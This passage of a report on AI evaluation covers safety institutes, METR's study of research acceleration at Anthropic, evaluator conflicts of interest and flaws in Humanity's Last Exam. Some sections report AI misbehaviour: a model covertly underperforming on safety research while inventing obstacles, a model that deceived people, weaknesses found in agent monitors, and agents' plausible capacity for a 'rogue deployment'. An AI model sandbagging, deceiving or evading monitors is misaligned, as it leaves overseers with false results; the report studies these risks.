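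The samples were also small. If the prompts were evenly spread, each language had about 600, or 120 for each type of harm. At a 90% success rate, 120 prompts give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The exercise could detect a large weakness in one language, but not reliably rank ten languages on one type of harm. It was more useful for improving the method. The participants recommended translations that suit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders.

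A later exercise in 2025 tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the part on hacking. The participants again focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best.

### Institutes in other countries

Most other national institutes are small or depend on a larger organisation. Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute in November 2024. Australia announced A$29.9 million in late 2025 to set one up. Singapore made an existing university centre its institute. The centre had received S$50 million in 2022 for research on trustworthy technology, so only part of that money can count as spending on AI evaluation. Japan placed its institute inside a government information technology agency, and South Korea placed its own inside a state electronics research institute. These arrangements save money on buildings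 and administration, but they make it hard to separate spending on AI testing from the host's other spending.

China is outside the network. Its closest equivalent to a national institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025 and brings together existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association represents its members abroad, and the members do the research. Its budget would therefore be a poor measure of how much China spends on testing.

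Joint tests by China and the network would be valuable because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Another route may be a new international body to monitor AI safety, which Finland and Norway have proposed. Twenty other countries have signed the proposal and the EU supports it, according to Uuk, but the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

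## METR, Anthropic and outside testing of AI companies

European officials can now demand access to AI models, but private organisations still do much of the outside testing, by agreement with the companies. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic that found the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Readers have to take much of the study on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

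### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research and development at the company, the concern that AISI's directors raised with the British prime minister.

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal records, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: measurements from two stages of training, the computing used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model.

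METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data. Even so, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected.

The study was cheap by industry standards. The labour cost a little over $300,000, assuming $600,000 a year for each specialist, as in the earlier rough estimate. Most evaluators could not have done the same study even with ten times that sum, because they would also have needed Anthropic's permission.

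### How METR reached its estimate

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from educational testing. In its usual form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise as ability passes that difficulty. Fitting this formula to all the results at once puts every model on the same scale, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explainer on the method.

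To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a break in the trend and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. In a hypothetical case where the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9, meaning that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast, not that the models were 1.9 times as capable.

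METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, comparing the period since October 2025 with the period before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The first explanation casts doubt on the higher ratio and the second on the lower one, so the main result remains uncertain.

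METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so METR could include models that the company never sold. Without them, Mowshowitz notes, someone could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at the old pace.

METR concluded overall that AI capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the result may not carry over to messier work.

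METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate.

A speed-up of that size implies a much larger gain for individual researchers. Cotra (2026) works this out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using only public information. She works at METR but had no part in the study. In her model, capabilities grow through more computing and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. If algorithms contributed two-thirds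 of progress to begin with, the multiple is 2.5.

Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much. Cotra widens the range to between 4 and 9 times, then raises her estimate to about 10 because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. The agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumed shares of labour and computing.

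Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development. These forecasters all now expect AI to replace human researchers at a leading company's level during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A lot therefore depends on a number that almost nobody outside METR and Anthropic can fully check.

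### What readers can and cannot check

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the redacted material. METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions about risk and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is a fair reason to withhold details of how it trains its models, since publishing them could speed up the race that worries METR. But the redactions also cover two of the most important parts of the study: the reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the acceleration, according to Cotra, and METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

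Readers can check the logic of the public argument, compare the ratio with public benchmark data, and see how much different methods change it. But they cannot recalculate the scores of unreleased models or judge whether the hidden evidence supports METR's reading. METR says much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Another team with the same files could therefore reasonably have reached a different figure.

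The obvious remedy is to show the evidence to more people without publishing it. A second evaluator or a government institute could repeat the analysis under the same secrecy rules. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the information. Lawmakers would then have access without needing Anthropic's consent, but few of them could interpret training data without help from people like METR's staff.

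### The August risk report

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company argues that the dangers from its models are acceptably low. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

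The public version of the report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

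The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning when the uncertainty is this large, but it mattered because the policy attaches consequences to one side of the threshold and the public wording made the company's position look clearer than its own analysts thought. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

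METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. It found little value in a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, because of the survey's small sample, wording and coarse questions. It also thought the argument did not account for the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work.

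The February report also relied on internal research tests and monitoring that outsiders could not see. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects with the company, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An evaluator without those connections would have had much less evidence to assess.

### What companies test for themselves

Companies do most of the testing of their own models. They usually publish the results in a system card, a long document that accompanies a new model and covers its abilities, behaviour and safeguards. A risk report covers the company's models and precautions together, so it can consider dangers that arise before any launch.

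Companies have advantages in testing their own models. They can examine a model throughout training, turn off its safeguards, and ask the engineers who built it about a strange result. They also know about models that nobody outside the company has heard of. These would be good reasons to keep companies involved in testing even if outside evaluators had unlimited money.

The quality of the evidence in system cards varies. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its own staff about how much more productive the model made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with an average of 152% and a median of 100%. With so few people, one very high answer can raise the average a lot, and readers can't question the respondents.

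An outside reviewer has less reason than the company to accept a convenient interpretation of test results. For example, the useful part of METR's reviews was often a disagreement with the company's reasoning rather than a new test. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic included this advice in the system card for the later version it released.

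Outsiders can also look for faults that insiders have missed. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI in October and also found some. Three weeks of one or two people's time is very little compared with what these companies spend, so it is worrying that testers keep finding problems this quickly.

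Outside testers can also compare companies, which no company can easily do alone. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises one finding, that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The finding does not mean that any agents had done so.

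### A model that did worse work on safety research

Evaluators are short of skilled people, and AI could help them get more done. Models already write test questions, grade answers and search transcripts for cheating. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported a problem with relying on them for this work.

OpenAI's staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles on some safety research. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

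The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some of the tasks were designed to be unpleasant, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. The model instead did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

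An evaluator could make up for lost output by running 1.6 times as many attempts. The larger danger is that the evaluator mistakes a wrong result for a real finding. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to build the best possible hacking scaffold for testing its successor. If the model abandons a working scaffold without saying so, the successor will score too low, and the evaluator may conclude that the successor is safe. Such false reassurance is most likely in the tests where it would do the most harm.

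Evaluators can guard against this by planting tasks they know the model can normally solve. A drop from 16% to 10% means losing three-eighths of the successes. If the model failed each planted task independently at that rate, it would pass five in a row about 10% of the time and ten in a row less than 1% of the time. Ten planted tasks would therefore usually expose the problem, unless the model could tell which tasks were planted. Evaluators can also give the same work to a second company's model, or repeat it with the word "safety" removed from the instructions.

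OpenAI's result means that some of the hours saved by AI labour have to go back into checking, and the savings will be smallest on sensitive tests. The result comes from particular tasks and one model, so it is not a reason to give up on AI labour. METR used free computing from Anthropic mostly for data analysis, so Claude may well have helped to analyse evidence about its own development. Checking that analysis with another company's model would be inexpensive.

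### How outside evaluators get money and access

METR relies mainly on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, AISI and The Audacious Project, a funding programme at the conference organiser TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on loss of control. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing from them.

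METR, once a small organisation, announced in August 2026 that it had secured around $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. That is about seven times what Congress gave the US government's testing centre for the year, though some of the commitments may cover several years. METR's website names at least 25 technical staff, so it probably finds it harder to recruit people than to pay them.

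Epoch AI also relies on philanthropy, but much more on one funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists three grants from Coefficient Giving in 2026, totalling about $26 million: $22.7 million for general support, $2.7 million for tracking data centres and $600,000 for computing. Epoch mostly tests models that anyone can pay to use, so a company that dislikes the results can't easily shut it out. But relying on public access also means that Epoch usually can't study a model before release or look inside the company that made it.

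Apollo Research had 19 staff in the 2025 count of safety researchers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri list it among the firms in Britain's growing assurance industry. Like METR, it needs a developer's agreement to test a model before launch. Its best-known work is on deception, where early access is especially useful because the developer can still change the model's training.

Accenture is a different kind of evaluator, a large consulting company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it alongside METR and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats. Accenture can supply far more people than a nonprofit and has long checked how organisations follow their own procedures, but it has less of a record in testing whether a model would deceive its developer. It also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so it has something to lose if the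 relationship goes badly.

### Conflicts of interest

Anthropic says an evaluator shouldn't hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule is sensible, but each form of support a company gives its evaluator creates a different kind of dependence.

Direct payment is the easiest to recognise. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Epoch later admitted it should have been more open with the mathematicians who contributed. There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but people had reason to doubt a score they might otherwise have accepted, which made the benchmark less useful to everyone, including OpenAI.

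Free computing creates a milder conflict, at least for an evaluator with cash reserves. If a company withdrew its credits, METR could buy the computing for many studies, while a university group might have to stop work. Adan and colleagues propose testing whether the provider can take the resources away, and by that test the same credits would compromise the university group much more.

Philanthropic funding also has conflicts of interest. METR receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, and from Eric Schmidt's Schmidt Sciences. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which Tallinn led. There is no sign that either influenced METR's work, and it isn't obvious which result an investor would want. Evidence that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is a warning about risk, but it could also attract buyers to the company's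 planned stock market listing.

Outside testers' dependence on AI companies for access is the hardest to remove, because no donor can provide that access. The terms have varied a lot even within METR's work for Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But readers can learn this only from a review that Anthropic allowed to be published, and they might never have known about one that it vetoed.

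The terms for the acceleration study were better because METR could at least say when Anthropic had removed something. For the Frontier Risk Report, the four companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded access in October by giving six METR employees company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can still require some redactions.

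Close access also creates problems. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and the company might not invite them back after a critical report. Evaluators also give thieves another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

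Experts are few, so the same groups work for both companies and regulators, which creates another conflict of interest. SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's models and is part of the team building biological and chemical tests for the EU AI Office. METR advises the office on loss of control while the Commission considers a case against Anthropic on that subject. A complete ban on such overlaps would remove much of the available expertise, so disclosure and a rule against working on both sides of the same case seem more practical.

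### Licensed auditors

METR has been careful about the word "audit". In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its later work is more in-depth, but companies can still choose whether to invite METR.

The draft Great American AI Act would require the most advanced companies to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the US government's testing centre. Transformer points out that companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. An unfavourable audit would therefore affect a company mainly through publicity, investors and the courts, unless another law attached a penalty to it.

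The best argument for this system is that it makes outside scrutiny routine. The companies that invite evaluators now may be the ones with the least to hide. A legal requirement would cover the others too, and regular fees would give auditors a steadier income than grants do. Private firms can also pay specialists more than a government agency can, and several firms might try different methods, while a single agency would settle on one.

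Supporters expect a large industry, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections for the world market in AI assurance as high as $276 billion by 2030. As with the British figures, most of that would probably be routine compliance work.

Cotra (2026) thinks, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that much of the talk about auditing is premature. Financial auditors check accounts against rules the profession has developed over a long time. AI companies do not make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a company ran the tests in its safety policy without knowing whether those tests would detect the danger.

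This objection is strong for questions such as deception but much weaker for others. An auditor could already check whether a company reported its token budgets, kept dangerous models off the internet, or left an unfavourable result out of its system card. Any competent person who read both the published and private versions of Anthropic's August report would have noticed the difference. A licence could start with checks like these and add more as methods improve.

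Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter more than the licence itself. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less.

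AI audits are harder to recheck than measurements of chimney smoke, and random assignment needs enough qualified firms to choose from. But a central pool funded by compulsory fees would be easy to set up with only a handful of companies. The licensing body would also have to be independent, since it would choose the auditors. After its troubles in 2026, the American centre would need much firmer protection from the White House to do this credibly.

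## Humanity's Last Exam and the making of public benchmarks

Much of METR's evidence about Anthropic is secret, whereas anyone can download a public benchmark and run it on any model they can access. Humanity's Last Exam is one of the best-known public benchmarks, with 2,500 expert questions in over 100 subjects. The best model scored 8% when the exam came out in January 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026.

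### How experts wrote the questions

Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* traces the exam to a conversation between Elon Musk and Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Musk thought existing tests such as MMLU, on which leading models were scoring over 90%, were too easy. The center created the exam with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers.

To gather questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) invited experts to submit original ones, each with an answer and a written explanation, and offered $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Everyone whose question was accepted could also be a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another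 asks for a translation of an inscription on a Roman-era tombstone.

The organisers first tested every question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. A question with a short exact answer could go forward only if all the models got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to be right, since it might have guessed. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then commented on these questions, contributors revised them, and a second round of review selected the final set. The organisers also kept a separate set of questions private.

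This filter guaranteed that the first scores would be low. o1 scored 8% on questions chosen partly because it had failed them, and it got that many right only because its answers vary between attempts and some of its guesses were lucky. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in the filtering, scored 13.4% on the questions without images. A new model can therefore score higher than the old ones without being more capable, because it fails different questions. This effect could account for several points of the 66-point rise since January 2025, but not for most of it.

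### Why the scores are hard to compare

The 8% and 74.2% scores also come from different test conditions. o1 had no tools, while Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score with tools. Tools helped from the beginning. Within weeks of the exam's release, OpenAI's deep research, which can search the web and run code, scored 26% (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity’s Last Exam*).

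*Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's system card for the earlier model Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. In the test with tools, the model could search the web, run code and use up to 3 million tokens. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by the same 8 points, it would score about 66% without them, which is the fairer figure to compare with o1's 8%.

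| Model | Date | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | January 2025 | 8% | No tools |
| OpenAI deep research | February 2025 | 26% | Web search and code |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 56.8% | No tools |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 64.7% | Web search and code |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 74.2% | With tools |

Scale AI's official leaderboard excludes scores achieved with tools, so the software company Zoom runs a second one. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* reports widespread confusion about which score is the record.

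Safeguards can also affect the score. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions when Artificial Analysis tested it, but still scored 53%. If the refused questions counted as wrong, Fable 5 got 58% of the rest right. If an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead and got about 46% right, Fable 5 got only about 54% of the rest right. DeepLearning.AI called 53% the highest score yet recorded, although Anthropic had already reported 56.8% for Mythos Preview. Anyone comparing two scores needs to know who ran each test and how they treated refusals.

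### Errors in the answer key

Some of the exam's official answers are probably wrong. Phan and colleagues had other experts work through samples of the questions and estimated that these experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported that about 29% of the answers to the text-only biology and chemistry questions conflicted with published research. It also pointed out that the exam's reviewers did not have to check an explanation fully if this would take more than five minutes.

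When a second expert disagrees with an official answer on Humanity's Last Exam, either one may be wrong. If the second experts were always right, a perfect model would score only about 85%. SWE-bench Verified had a similar limit of around 84%. Fable 5.2 is perhaps 10 points below the 85% limit, so Humanity's Last Exam may soon be unable to separate the best models.

The filter probably made the errors more common. A model that answers correctly will "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong, so bad questions pass the filter more easily than good ones. In an invented case, 5% of the submitted questions have wrong answers, and the models can solve 70% of the others. Out of every 100 submissions, all 5 bad questions survive, along with 28.5 of the good ones. Bad questions now make up

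5 / (5 + 28.5) ≈ 15%

of the exam. If better models could solve 95% of the good questions, fewer than 5 of those would survive, and about half of the exam would be wrong. Anyone who builds a successor in the same way will therefore need much more careful checking.

The makers have revised the exam several times. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had 3,000 questions, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* had 2,700, and the final version has 2,500. Some of the deleted questions were too easy to look up. Scale Labs describes using models with web search to find these and replacing some of them from a pool of spare questions.

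The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it when Artificial Analysis tested the model in October 2026. The smaller set gives less precise scores, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points either way for 68% on 1,000 questions, compared with 1.7 points for 74.2% on 2,500. Removing errors that could affect 15% of the questions is worth that loss of precision. The cleaner answer key makes a high score easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the questions harder, and HLE-Diamond will probably not remain a useful test of the best models for long.

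### Leaked questions

A public exam can also leak into training data, as SWE-bench Verified did, because people discuss the questions online and sometimes post the answers. If a model would get a share p of the questions right by itself and has memorised a random share q of the answers, its score is

s = p + q(1 − p)

If a model scored 74.2% with 10% of the answers memorised, its true rate would be about 71%. With 20% memorised, it would be about 68%. So even a fairly large leak would explain only a small part of the rise since 2025. But it could easily explain a 3-point gap between two leading models, the kind that companies advertise.

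Evaluators can use the private questions to detect leaks. If a model scored 74% on the public questions and 68% on equally hard private ones, the formula would give a q of about 19%. But to test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the private questions to the developer's computers and rely on the developer not to keep them, so the private set becomes less secure with each use.

Web search creates a second kind of leak, because the model can look up answers during the exam. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked websites known to discuss the exam. It also had another Claude model check all the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had found answers online, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. These precautions are sensible, but a blocklist covers only the websites that someone has thought of. Anthropic also used one of its own models both to grade the answers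 and to look for cheating, so a second check with another company's model would be worthwhile.

### What a replacement would cost

The $500,000 in prizes comes to $200 for each question in the final exam. That figure greatly understates the value of the work, because about four in five of the accepted questions won no prize money and the people who wrote them worked for the credit. Contributors also spent time on thousands of questions that the organisers rejected.

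A better-checked successor might pay two experts to spend two hours each on every question. At $100 an hour, this would cost $400 per question. If half the candidate questions turned out to be wrong, the organisers would have to check 5,000 to keep 2,500, which would cost $2 million. Paying the question writers another $1 million would bring the total to about $3 million. Anthropic spent that much on research computing roughly every three hours in the first half of 2026. The AI industry could easily afford a new exam every year, although few universities could.

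Finding experts for a second exam would be harder than finding the money. Contributors needed over 70,000 attempts to produce 13,000 questions that the models of 2024 failed, a success rate of about 19%. If today's models reduced that rate to 2%, the same number of questions would take 650,000 attempts. This fits Esposito and Zhang's argument that questions become more expensive to produce as they get harder. Experts may also be less willing to volunteer after seeing how quickly models caught up with the first exam.

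It might be wiser to stop writing exams of this kind. The first version of the paper called Humanity's Last Exam the last closed-ended (fixed-answer) academic benchmark with such broad coverage. Phan and colleagues also warned that a high score alone would not show that a model can do independent research. Fixed answers let a computer grade the questions cheaply, but they rule out most of what researchers do, such as choosing a problem or deciding which result matters.

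### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group whose benchmark index METR's study drew on, has tried a more realistic test. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of human colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

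Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

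A model can average 82% and still fail every task, because work that is mostly good may not be good enough to publish. For example, if a report must meet 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all 20 in only about 2% of reports. An employer who has to find and fix the remaining mistakes may save little time. The average is useful for tracking progress, but the number of tasks that meet the standard is closer to what an employer needs to know.

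The 17-point gap between two models that tie on the index is a problem for anyone choosing between them by the index. An index can hide large differences because it combines many skills into one number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down the results for two earlier models whose totals were 2 points apart. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch's own work needs other skills, which most benchmarks in its index were not designed to test.

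Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can make models look better than they are at real work. Many benchmarks compare new models with old ones rather than with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Finally, developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the test. Humanity's Last Exam clearly favours tasks that are easy to grade, and developers may also train models for it.

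Epoch's test is a more valid measure of Epoch's own work, but its results are less informative about work elsewhere. Eleven tasks are too few for a precise result. A model that could meet the standard on 20% of such tasks would fail all 11 about 9% of the time. The graders also had a personal interest in the result, since they were judging whether AI can do their jobs. Epoch could reduce this bias by mixing in work by people and not telling the graders which was which.

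### The cost of grading by hand

Six models doing 11 tasks each produce 66 pieces of work. If each takes three hours to grade, one person needs 198 hours, or about five working weeks. Epoch can afford that, but it has to repeat the work for every new model, and both leading models from October had successors by the November report. At the same speed, grading 2,500 pieces of work from a single model would take one person almost four years. Few organisations can pay for careful expert grading of a test with thousands of items.

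Using a language model as the grader would make grading much cheaper, but Epoch's results give good reason for caution, because the models ranked their own output above better human work. Such a model might grade short biology answers reliably but still grade research articles poorly, since the quality of an article is partly a matter of judgement.

Some newer benchmarks try to cover professional work on a larger scale. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research company SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company made the 206 tasks with 14 specialised data suppliers. The best model scored 12% at its launch in November, which leaves far more room for improvement than on Humanity's Last Exam. But a score of 12% on 206 tasks has a margin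 of error of about 4.4 points either way, and SemiAnalysis chose the fields based on what it expects to be profitable. It deliberately left out government, for example, so an official deciding whether to use AI for casework would learn little from the benchmark.

### Universities and the upkeep of benchmarks

Universities have many of the experts that a good benchmark needs, and they don't sell AI models, but they work slowly. The peer-reviewed version of Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, appeared in *Nature* on 29 January 2026, a year after the first version. The best score on the exam took only two years or less to rise from 8% to 74.2%. Having to win a grant first would have made the process even longer. Shorter grants with quick decisions would help, as would a permanent team that could start on a new benchmark without applying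 for new money.

Computing costs are a smaller obstacle for an exam than for long hacking tests. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. If it wrote 30,000 tokens per question, the 2,500 questions would cost about $3,000. Many research groups could pay that for one model but not for every new release. Free credits from AI companies can cover the difference, but they make the group somewhat less independent.

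Money can't buy every kind of access to AI models. A university group normally tests the public version of a model, with its safeguards on. If the model refuses 9% of the questions, the group can't tell how many of them it would have answered correctly. Companies also retire old models, which can make published experiments impossible to repeat. Giving accredited researchers access to retired models and to versions without safeguards would solve both problems without a large grant.

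Academic careers also reward creating benchmarks more than maintaining them. A new benchmark can become a conference paper that others cite for years, while someone who corrects 200 answers in an old one may get only a line in the acknowledgements. Yet the corrections could be more useful, because many people already rely on the old benchmark. Funders could reserve part of each benchmark grant for correcting the benchmark after release and withdrawing it when it stops being useful. Conferences could accept careful audits of existing benchmarks as full papers.

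Only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of validity, so there is plenty to correct. Epoch has begun to review benchmarks one at a time. In October 2026 it published verdicts on four, rating one verified and three flawed, according to Mantell and Stewart. It could not reach a verdict on four others because there was too little published information. Eight benchmarks are far too few to estimate how common flaws are, but it is telling that an experienced outside group could not judge half of them.

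In a 2023 *Science* article, Ryan Burnell and colleagues called on researchers to publish a model's result on each question, not only its average. This takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator already has the data. Readers could then make the more precise paired comparisons that Miller recommends, and errors in the exam would be easier to find. If five strong models from different companies all give the same answer and it differs from the official one, an expert should check that question first. Checking 100 such questions for two hours each would take 200 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for the whole exam.

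The main objection is that publishing a model's full answers could leak the correct ones into training data. Evaluators can avoid most of this risk by publishing only an identifying number for each question and whether the model got it right, and sharing the full answers with researchers who agree to keep them private. Companies may have a less respectable reason to refuse, since results for each question would also make it easier to see when a record score depends on a few doubtful ones.

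## Tools for understanding how models work

Researchers can study how a model reaches its answers by analysing the numbers inside it or reading the written record of what it did, and software now helps with both. Publishing the model's result on every exam question would show only which questions it gets wrong.

### Splitting activations into features

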